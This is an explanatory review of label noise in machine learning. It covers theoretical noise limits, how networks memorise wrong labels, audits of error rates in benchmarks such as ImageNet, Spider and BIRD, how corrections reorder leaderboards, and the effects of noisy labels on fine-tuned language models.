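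Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that when label errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grow, with no special treatment of the noise, as long as the true class remains the most likely label. With enough errors, the true class becomes the least likely label. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested the extreme case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by labeling every training image with a randomly chosen wrong digit. The network learned to avoid the correct digit, and its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% it would get by guessing.

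With class-dependent noise, how much noise a class can take depends on which wrong labels its examples get. If the input leaves no doubt about its class, the learner predicts correctly as long as the correct label is the largest entry in that class's row. The limit is therefore again (K − 1)/K if the errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes, but 50% if they all go to one. Priebe and colleagues simulated both patterns with image classifiers, and their results agreed with both limits.

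If the input is ambiguous, the answer can change much earlier, as it did for COUNT. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Gábor Lugosi that, for two classes with noise rates a and b, the learner's error can be up to 1 + 2|a − b|/(1 − 2·max(a, b)) times the best possible classifier's. With rates of 30% and 5%, the factor is 2.25. Because this factor multiplies the best classifier's error, unequal noise does most harm on tasks that are already ambiguous.

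With input-dependent noise, each input has its own noise matrix. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how much of the true signal survives at a given input. For each class other than the most probable true one, they subtract its recorded probability from the highest recorded probability, do the same with the true probabilities, and divide the first difference by the second. The signal is the smallest of these ratios. Suppose an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes. If its recorded probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%, the signal is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. If every such input is labeled as the third class, the signal is (1 − 1)/(1 − 0) = 0.

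Zhu and colleagues prove that more data cannot help where the signal is zero. If the noise wipes out the signal on a share ε of inputs, then in the worst case every learning method has an extra error of at least ε(K − 1)/K, the same as from random guessing on those inputs. They also show that training as if all labels were correct comes close to the lowest possible worst-case error. Methods that correct for noise can do better only with further assumptions or information about the noise, as covered in the discussion of training methods.

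### One noise rate, two outcomes

The effect of wrong labels depends on their pattern. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training questions are labeled with the wrong operator, and an ideal learner gives each type of question its most common label. If the errors are scattered, correct labels are still the majority for every type, and the learner gets every question right.

In the second case, 80 of the errors fall among 120 questions of one type, such as ones that ask for a "total", and all 80 have the same wrong operator. The other 20 are scattered. Wrong labels outnumber right ones 80 to 40 for that type, so the learner gets all 120 questions wrong and its true accuracy is 88%.

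If the test set has the same flaws in the same proportions, the damage doesn't show in the scores. The learner matches the recorded label on 80 of the 120 questions and on 860 of the other 880, so it scores 94%. A perfect model matches only 40 of the 120 and the same 860 of the rest, so it scores 90%.

| Where the 100 errors fall | Learner's true accuracy | Learner's score on the flawed test set | Perfect model's score |
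|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 80 among 120 similar questions | 88% | 94% | 90% |

The change from harmless to harmful is abrupt. With 59 errors in the group of 120, the learner gets every question right, and with 61 it gets all 120 wrong. The errors also have to give the same wrong operator to do harm. If the 80 wrong labels were spread evenly over the five wrong operators, each would appear 16 times, and the correct operator would still be the most common, with 40.

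A "type" of question is any group that the learner can tell apart from the others. In the earlier example, annotators mislabel only the COUNT questions that contain "the number of". For a crude learner that treats all the wordings alike, 70% of the labels are correct, so it always answers COUNT. A more capable learner tells the wordings apart and gets every "the number of" question wrong. Systematic errors can therefore harm better models more, which may be one reason the larger image classifiers that Northcutt and colleagues tested matched wrong test labels more often.

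### Networks can memorise the errors

Unlike an ideal learner, a real network can reproduce scattered label errors. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing every training label with a random one, which left nothing general to learn. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fitted the random labels with 100% accuracy. It scored 9.8% on test images, which is chance, compared with 86% when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Neither experiment needed changes to the training settings.

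Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values that describe each example. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is just over 100,000 parameters. When they randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

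Memorising wrong labels can make a model answer new questions wrongly. Suppose a program stores every training question and answers a new one by copying the label of the closest stored question. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the program gets a tenth of new questions wrong, even if the closest stored question always has the same correct label as the new one. A network can memorise an error without spreading it this far. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still gave substantially different answers on unseen images.

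### Patterns first, exceptions later

Networks usually learn what examples have in common before they memorise the exceptions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random labels.

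In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped 40% of CIFAR-10's labels and trained a 34-layer network on the data. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Later, it switched to predicting the wrong labels it had been given.

One explanation is how strongly each example pulls on the network during training. The pull is proportional to the gap between the probability the network assigns to a class and the label, which is 1 or 0. Suppose 10% of a group of similar examples have wrong labels. When the network gives the true class a probability of 60%, each correct label pulls with a strength of 0.4 and each wrong one with 0.6. Weighted by their share of the group, the correct labels pull with 0.36 and the wrong ones with 0.06, so the network moves towards the true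 class. At a probability of 90%, the two pulls are equal, at 0.09 each. An ideal learner would stop there, because 90% is the share of correct labels. A large network can go further by using details peculiar to single examples, and then it starts to memorise them.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier, so the effect does not require a deep network. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the proof to a two-layer network that learns its own features from simplified data. In the first stage, the network fits every correct label and classifies every mislabelled example by its true class. In the second stage, it memorises some of the errors, and its test error ends up at least half the noise rate of the less noisy class. This bound assumes that the test set reuses the irrelevant details of the training examples, so it does not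 apply directly to real data.

### How much random noise can a network take?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correct labels and added randomly labelled copies of the images. Because a random label is sometimes right by luck, the noise rate is a little lower than the share of added examples:

| Dataset | Random labels added per correct one | Noise rate | Test accuracy |
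|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (label among the five best guesses) |

The MNIST result is close to the theoretical limit of 90%. Rolnick and colleagues then added 20 noisy labels per correct one and made particular wrong digits more likely than others. Accuracy stayed near what it was when the noise was spread evenly, until the favoured wrong digit was almost as common as the right one, as the flipping condition implies.

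This design is easier for a network to handle than ordinary label noise. It adds wrong labels without removing correct ones, whereas in a dataset of fixed size every wrong label replaces a correct one. It also repeats the same image many times with conflicting labels, which a network cannot memorise. When Rolnick and colleagues replaced the repeated images with new ones on a small part of MNIST, the result was essentially the same. They also found that the network needed more correct labels as the noise rose.

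With a fixed amount of data, label noise can reduce accuracy even when it is well below the flipping point. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a network that picks one of several named options for a text such as a support ticket. They corrupted some of the labels in a training set of 2,818 examples and tested on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. Randomly corrupting 10% of the training labels made no detectable difference, and corrupting 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead replaced 20% of the labels with the option that models trained on unaltered labels most often confuse with the right one.

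Four in five labels were still correct in both 20% runs, so an ideal learner would have lost nothing on texts that clearly fit one option. The losses must come from ambiguous texts, the limited amount of data, or memorised errors. Each figure comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to help pick the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of noise.

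### Exceptions to early learning

Models don't always learn general patterns before they fit wrong labels. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones. A three-layer network trained on MNIST did the same when each training step used the whole dataset. Most training uses small batches, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary practice.

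Liu and Lu also found that networks trained with 80% wrong labels had still learned the addition rule, although fitting those labels made them give many wrong answers. When Liu and Lu kept only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy was nearly perfect. With 113 possible answers, the theoretical limit for random noise is 99%, so the rule was recoverable in principle.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) show in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that stopping training early often does not help, although it should if networks learn wrong labels last. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images and 1,400 pictures of cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small and shallow networks got worse on new images of cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks reached their best test accuracy after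 they had memorised every car, and lost little of it with further training. Replacing the cars with randomly labelled cats and dogs gave the same pattern.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová can explain only for kernel methods why a model trained on some wrong labels may do best without stopping early. These methods predict from measured similarity to the training examples and are simple enough to analyse exactly. The outcome depends on the balance between the part of the similarity measure that captures the rule the examples share and the part that lets the method fit individual labels. At one particular balance, training to the end beats stopping at any earlier point. How deep networks arrive at something similar is an open question. Even when a network gains nothing from stopping early, it can still do worse than it would have with clean labels.

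Nearly all these experiments use artificial errors. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new labels for the CIFAR training images from crowd workers and found that the workers' mistakes pose problems that artificial noise does not. Some training dynamics are similar for both kinds of error, however. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tracks a statistic of the network's gradients that rises and then collapses around the time of memorisation. The statistic followed a similar course on the crowd workers' errors and on random ones.

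### What accuracy does not show

Wrong labels can distort a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, an ideal learner gives even a certain answer a probability of at most 90%. A system that passes uncertain questions to a person would then pass on too many. In Khan and Misri's experiments, the model Laya was overconfident after training on clean labels, but its average confidence was below its accuracy in every noisy run. This may be partly because they adjusted its confidence using examples with the same share of wrong labels. Networks large enough to memorise the errors may behave differently, and in Liu and Lu's experiments larger networks were generally more confident.

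Accuracy also hides damage to rare classes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions need SUM, but 11 of those are labeled "none". A learner that can't tell the 20 questions apart will answer "none" for all of them and never answer SUM, yet the noise rate is only 1.1% and accuracy is still 98%. Random noise can also corrupt most of a rare class's labels. With a noise rate of 10% spread evenly over six operators, 2% of the questions that need another operator are labeled SUM. If only 1% of questions need SUM, about two thirds of the SUM labels are wrong.

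Real label errors often harm rare classes more than random errors do. *CARE* (2026), a study of datasets with many rare classes, notes that rare classes tend to have higher noise rates than common ones. Rare-class examples can also be mislabelled as common classes more often than the reverse, which makes the imbalance worse, as *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) points out. Early learning gives rare classes little protection, because a network can take as long to fit a correct but unusual example as to fit an error. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested a version of a tissue image dataset in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Early in training, the network fitted some correctly labelled images of rare classes worse than mislabelled images. Two methods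 designed for noisy labels beat ordinary training on overall accuracy but did worse on the rare classes.

The size of the network also affects how much harm label noise does. As networks grow, their test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where they are just large enough to fit all their training labels, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and label noise raises the peak. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 the peak grew with 10% and 20% added noise and moved towards larger networks, because fitting more errors takes more capacity.

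*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) suggests that the effect of wrong labels depends partly on the size of the network. Small networks fitted most of the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Networks near the peak in test error fitted both, but their predictions changed sharply close to the training examples, especially the mislabelled ones. Larger networks also fitted both, but their predictions changed more smoothly. The usual explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity has few ways to fit every label and must change its predictions sharply around each error, while a larger one has many ways and tends to find a smoother one.

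A similar peak in test error can appear over the course of training. In the experiments of *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), test accuracy dipped and recovered at 10% and 20% label noise, but not at 0%. An experiment with one network and one length of training can therefore overstate the harm from label noise if that network is near the peak, or understate it if a larger or smaller network would have lost more accuracy.

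## How common are label errors in other benchmarks, and what do they do to scores?

Published error rates for benchmarks range from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. Part of that range comes from the auditors' methods, since different groups have put the error rate of BIRD's development set anywhere between 7% and 50%. The effect on scores also varies. Correcting ImageNet's labels hardly changed the order of 34 models, but correcting a sample of 100 BIRD questions moved 16 systems an average of five places in the ranking.

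### Ten common test sets

The broadest audit covers ten datasets of images, text and sound. Northcutt and colleagues used software to flag examples whose recorded label looked unlikely, then showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers. For the two largest datasets, they showed workers only a random sample of the flagged examples. The workers chose between the recorded label, an alternative that the software suggested, both, and neither. They counted an example as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the recorded label.

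| Dataset | Contents | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54 |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09 |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35 |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85 |
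| QuickDraw | line drawings | 10.12 |

Northcutt and colleagues put the average label error rate at 3.3%. They call this a lower bound because workers checked only the examples that the software had flagged. But they define errors broadly. Of the 2,916 errors they counted in ImageNet, a majority of workers preferred the label the software suggested in 1,428, saw both objects in 597, and saw neither in 293. The other 598 had no majority. Only the first group clearly had one label that should have been another, and it makes up 2.9% of the images. The share of clear errors is smaller in IMDB, where workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 errors. That leaves 0.7% of the reviews with a clearly wrong label.

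### Five error rates for ImageNet

To estimate how many errors the software had missed, Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to review one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The experts judged 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%. However, more than half of these mislabelled images did contain the labelled object alongside another one.

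*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two other projects in which people relabelled the same 50,000 images. In ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, and Guo counts a label as wrong only if none of the boxes has that class. In ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives another figure for part of the ReImageNet data.

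| Who judged the labels | Error rate | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, Northcutt and colleagues | 5.8% | a flagged image for which fewer than three of five chose the recorded label |
| ReImageNet, part of the data, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* | 8.1% of 30,908 records | the corrected label differs from the recorded one |
| ReImageNet, Guo | 11.1% | the recorded class is not in the picture |
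| ReaL, Guo | 15.7% | raters did not accept the recorded class |
| Experts, Northcutt and colleagues | about 20% | the recorded label is wrong, or another label fits too |

Images with several objects explain much of the spread in estimates. According to ReImageNet, a further 30% of the images show more than one labelled object, and Guo treats the labels on those images as correct. Applying the same rule to the experts' verdicts lowers the experts' estimate from nearly 20% to about 9%, close to Guo's 11.1%. Even under similar rules, ReImageNet and ReaL agree on whether the recorded label is right for only 86% of the images.

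### Hard benchmarks collect label errors

When models score too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the examples that current models get wrong. This also selects mislabelled examples, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet with 66 classifiers. All of them failed on 1,892 images, and 61% of those that annotators could decide on had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. By that count, about a fifth of all the mislabelled images were selected, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the selected images were correctly labelled pictures of one object, which are the hard examples a benchmark builder wants.

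ImageNet-Hard was made in this way, and 32% of its images that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The problem can be avoided. For ImageNet-A, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering. One annotator, who relabelled a sample for Guo without seeing the recorded labels, found about 10% of them wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

### Spider and BIRD

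The estimates for text-to-SQL benchmarks differ even more. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems* (Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur, 2022) reports seven wrong gold queries among Spider's 1,034 development questions, or 0.7%. One question asks for airlines with at least ten flights, but the gold query returns those with more than ten. The researchers found these errors while analysing their own system's mistakes, and they call the figure a minimum.

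Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, checked Spider's 2,147 test questions. They asked several language models for up to three queries per question and read the gold queries that matched none of them. They list 43 questions, or 2%, whose gold query is probably wrong. Another 335 (about 15%) have a gold query that sorts the rows and keeps only the top few, which makes the choice arbitrary when rows tie, for example when the question asks for the oldest person and two people are equally old. Renggli and colleagues mostly treat this as a fault in the question, not the label.

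In *SALUS* (2026), Zhou, Colaco and colleagues cite a much higher figure for the same test set, 810 wrong examples (37.7%), which Yang and colleagues found by hand. Zhou and colleagues also checked 200 random questions from BIRD's development set and judged 34% of the annotations wrong. They then built software that compares the answers of several language models, and with it estimated a rate of 37% for the whole development set. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day manual review of the development set that produced 412 corrections.

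| Benchmark | Audit | Faulty examples | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider development set | Zeng and colleagues | 7 of 1,034 (0.7%) | wrong gold queries noticed during error analysis |
| Spider development set | Zhou and colleagues | about 27% | software estimate |
| Spider test set | Renggli and colleagues | 43 of 2,147 (2%) | probably wrong gold queries |
| Spider test set | Yang and colleagues | 810 of 2,147 (37.7%) | manual check |
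| BIRD development set | NL2SQL-BUGs | 106 of 1,534 (6.9%) | errors found by language models and a manual check |
| BIRD development set | *MCI-SQL* | 412 of 1,534 (26.9%) | mismatches between question, background knowledge and query |
| BIRD development set | Zhou and colleagues | 68 of 200 (34%) | wrong queries, ambiguous questions and inconsistent data |
| BIRD development set | Yang and colleagues | 768 of 1,534 (50.1%) | manual check |
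| BIRD, financial questions | Wretblad and colleagues | 22 of 106 (21%) | wrong gold queries only |
| BIRD, financial questions | Wretblad and colleagues | 52 of 106 (49%) | any fault, including misspelled questions |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Jin and Zhu | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | wrong queries, wrong background knowledge and ambiguous questions |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Jin and Zhu | 76 of 121 (62.8%) | the same |

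The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025. It still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found in their sample, so at least 23% of the sampled annotations remain wrong by their standard.

### What the 52.8% contains

To audit BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from the development set, Jin and Zhu first had software write a report on every question. Two researchers then independently checked each report of a fault, and the full team of four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same faults in other questions about the same database and added errors that a team at Arcwise had found earlier. The software flagged 274 questions, and the researchers confirmed faults in 228 of them.

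They sorted the faults into four types, and one question can have several:

- In 152 of the 263 faulty questions, the query misreads the data or the structure of the database. Some queries about schools, for instance, do not exclude the school districts listed in the same table.
- In 78, the question is ambiguous or does not make clear what the output should look like.
- In 77, the query contradicts the wording of the question, for example by including the end points of a range that the question excludes.
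- In 28, the annotator got a fact about the subject wrong. One query about grades 1 to 12 uses the enrolment for "K-12", which includes kindergarten.

The audit gives one total for all four types, but wrong queries and ambiguous questions affect scores differently. If 10% of a benchmark's gold queries are plainly wrong and return the wrong result, a perfect system scores 90%. If 10% of the questions instead have two equally good readings, of which the benchmark accepts one, a perfect system that guesses between them scores about 95%, and one that has learned the annotators' habits can score 100%. An expert can also replace a wrong query without changing the question, but has to rewrite an ambiguous question or accept several answers to it.

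Ambiguity accounts for only part of the 52.8%. It is the only fault in at most 78 of the faulty questions, so at least 185, or 37% of Mini-Dev, have another kind of fault. The same calculation gives at least 48% for Spider 2.0-Snow. Both figures are still far above the 0.7% and 2% for Spider, whose auditors searched much less thoroughly.

### Sixteen systems on corrected questions

Jin and Zhu also tested how the errors affect a leaderboard. They drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the background knowledge in 17, often more than one of these. In six cases they also altered the database, so that a wrong query would no longer return the right answer by chance. They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions of the sample.

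Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected questions and four scored lower. The relative changes ran from −7% to +31%:

| System | Rank before | Rank after | Relative change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) | +31% (62% to 81%) |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) | +27% |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 | +29% |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 | lower |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 | lower |
| GSR | 4 | 13 | +3% |

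GSR lost nine places even though its score rose slightly, because most other systems gained far more. SFT CodeS-15B had the largest fall in score, from 56% to 52%.

CHESS gained 26 questions after the corrections. For 12 of them, only the gold query had changed, and CHESS's answer matched the corrected query on 11 of those, so the benchmark had been marking correct answers wrong. For the other 14, the question or the background knowledge had also changed, and some of that gain may come from clearer wording. Changes in wording may also explain some of SFT CodeS-15B's losses, since ten of the 13 questions it lost had been rewritten. Its fall is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the annotators' mistakes, except on two questions where it left out DISTINCT as the annotators had.

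Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample was fairly representative. The correlation between the rankings on the original and corrected questions was only 0.32.

### What 100 questions can show

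With 16 systems, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the original and corrected rankings could be unrelated or fairly similar, but they are very unlikely to be the same.

Ranks also exaggerate small differences. The published changes imply that before correction GenaSQL scored 64% in sixth place and MAC-SQL 58% in fourteenth, so six questions separated systems eight places apart. If two equally good systems get different results on 20 of 100 questions, their scores will typically differ by four or five points by chance. A second sample of 100 corrected questions might put the systems in another order.

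The changes in score are more reliable than the ranks, because each system answered the same questions before and after the corrections. CHESS gained 26 questions and rose from 62% to 81%, so it must have lost seven, and a split of 26 to 7 is very unlikely to be chance. But Jin and Zhu list only four losses on corrected questions. The other three probably changed because CHESS does not always write the same query for the same question.

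Zhou and colleagues calculated that, with 37% of the annotations wrong, a gap of less than about five points on the development set does not reliably show which of two systems is better. The top systems on the BIRD leaderboard are one to three points apart, and they could not reliably distinguish the first system from the next 20. The calculation depends on their software's estimate of the error rate, although their manual check gave nearly the same rate.

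The ranking also depends on what the auditors correct. When Jin and Zhu corrected only the queries by hand and left the questions unchanged, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from the full correction.

Wretblad and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect on BIRD's 106 financial questions. They compared a single plain prompt with DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, two methods that split the task into a chain of prompts, all using the language model GPT-3.5. On the original questions, MAC-SQL was slightly ahead. When they corrected only the gold queries, MAC-SQL was level with DIN-SQL, and the plain prompt beat both. When they also corrected the faulty questions, every score rose and DIN-SQL was slightly ahead of the other two. GPT-4 with the plain prompt scored best on this version.

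This is weak evidence that elaborate prompting is useless, because it comes from one run in which each question counted for almost a point. But it shows that a method's advantage can depend on faults in the benchmark. It also fits MAC-SQL's rise in the larger test, where Jin and Zhu had corrected questions as well as queries.

### Why ImageNet's ranking held

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models and got almost the same order with the original test set as with the corrected one. The two rankings differed much more on the 1,428 images whose wrong label had a clear replacement. On those images, the large network NASNet ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

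These images have little influence on the overall score because they are so few. Northcutt and colleagues raised the share of originally mislabelled images by removing correctly labelled ones at random. Once that share had grown from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 was more accurate on the corrected labels than the larger ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a rise of five percentage points was enough for VGG-11 to overtake the larger VGG-19. The larger models still scored higher on the original labels, so a developer who relied on those labels would choose the less accurate model.

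A small share of mislabelled images can decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose a large model beats a small one by 1 point on ordinary images but trails it by 10 points on the originally mislabelled ones. If the mislabelled images make up a share N of the test set, the two models tie when 10 × N = 1 × (1 − N), so N = 1/11, or about 9%.

The way Northcutt and colleagues chose the images may exaggerate the reversal. Their software used a ResNet-50's predictions to propose new labels, and an image entered the group of 1,428 only if workers preferred the proposed label. This favours models that agree with ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd place on these images. The group also probably lacks mislabelled images on which ResNet-50 repeated the wrong label.

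### When errors cancel out and when they reorder

Both results follow from the same formula. Let e be the share of test examples with a wrong label. On those examples, let t be the share that a model answers correctly and m the share on which it matches the wrong label. Correcting the labels changes the model's score by

e × (t − m)

If t − m is the same for two models, correcting the errors changes both scores equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Otherwise the gap can change by at most 2e, because t − m always lies between −1 and 1. This limit is 1.4 points for Spider, where Zeng and colleagues found an error rate of 0.7%, and 5.8 points for ImageNet, where the rate is 2.9%. In the BIRD sample, where 48% of the questions were corrected, the limit is 96 points, so almost any ranking could change. These limits hold only if the audit has found every error.

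Random errors narrow the gaps between models but usually don't change their order, because m in the formula is small for every model. Errors reorder models when some have learned to repeat them and others have not. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a model that had learned the errors outscored a perfect one. Errors can also reorder models when a wrong label happens to match the answer one system tends to give. In the BIRD sample, correcting the errors raised CHESS's score by 19 points and lowered SFT CodeS-15B's by 4, widening the gap between them by 23 points.

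A high rate of label errors does not always change a ranking much. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images from ImageNet have no correct label, but rescoring against the objects in the pictures moved the top ten models by at most two places. The best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point, which Guo could not distinguish from no change. The leading models presumably gained and lost about equally on these images.

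Label errors are most likely to distort a ranking when the scores are close and the error rate is high, as in RVL-CDIP, a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, while successive versions of a leading model, LayoutLM, differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points. If the test set has the same error rate, a model that always gave the true category would score 89.5%. To reach 98.8%, a score the paper discusses, a model would have to reproduce at least about 89% of the wrong labels. Many of these labels may be easy to copy, since about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data.

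## How much do wrong labels harm language models in supervised fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning takes a model trained on a large body of general text and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. The model often favours the right answer before it sees any labels, so a wrong label has to counteract that earlier training. Experiments partly support this. When a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the drop in performance can be too small to detect. However, annotators' real mistakes do more damage, and in one task errors in 5.5% of the labels lowered performance by about four points.

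### Random errors and typing mistakes

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (Li and Sen, 2026) compared label errors with errors in the input text. Li and Sen fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion) on three tasks: classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions from a passage, and translating English into French. Each task had 10,000 or 20,000 training examples.

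They then corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. To make label errors, they reversed the verdict on a review or swapped the answer or translation for an unrelated one. To make input errors, they misspelled about a tenth of the words or added grammatical mistakes, such as "the food were terrible". They left the test sets clean. The table shows the effect of the label errors, measured by accuracy for reviews and by overlap with the reference text, from 0 to 100, for the other two tasks.

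| Task | Model | Original labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
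| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Spelling and grammar mistakes never lowered the score by more than about two points, even when 40% of the examples contained them, and sometimes the score rose slightly. The model can still learn from a misspelled review if its label is correct.

The differences between tasks partly fit the rule that errors do the most harm when they are alike. A review can be mislabeled in only one way, so at a 40% error rate, correct labels outnumber wrong ones only 60 to 40. The wrong translations were unrelated French sentences with nothing in common, and the two models that could translate lost only about two points. But the wrong answers to questions were just as varied, and Qwen2 lost 18 points on that task.

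Results from a single training run are unreliable at the highest noise rates. Llama-2 scored better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with none, and worse on questions at 30% than at 40%. Li and Sen repeated the review task at 40% with three other random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

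The harm also depends on which examples have the wrong labels. When Li and Sen reversed 40% of the review labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. When they instead chose the examples by their influence on training, it scored 75.5%, which is the figure in the table. The table may therefore overstate the harm from random errors.

### How far does pretraining protect a model?

The experiments on Laya, the network that picks one of several named options for a text, allow a rough test. Khan and Misri also trained a simple classifier on the same corrupted labels. It had no pretraining and weighs the words and character sequences in a text. Laya (86.9%) and the simple classifier (85.9%) were about equally accurate with unaltered labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each lost with corrupted labels.

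| Corrupted training labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, spread evenly | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| 20%, spread evenly | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 40%, spread evenly | 8.7 | 19.5 |
| 20%, moved to the most confusable option | 7.4 | 10.1 |

Laya lost at most half as many points as the simple classifier when the errors were spread evenly, but about three quarters as many when the errors went to confusable options. This is consistent with prior knowledge protecting the pretrained model, since that knowledge would help less against a wrong label that looks plausible. But the two classifiers also differ in design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

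The harm in this experiment seems to come from the wrong labels, and hardly at all from the loss of correct ones. Laya scored 87.0% when it trained on only 2,108 rows with unaltered labels, as good as its score with all 2,818. Removing the 548 corrupted rows would probably not have lowered its score, whereas training on them lowered it by 3.4 or 7.4 points. Wrong labels also seem to do more harm in smaller datasets. With half the rows, evenly spread errors in 20% of the labels lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4.

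Confusable errors could be worse because all the errors in a class point to the same wrong option, or because that option is plausible. Khan and Misri did not test a fixed but implausible replacement, which would have separated the two effects.

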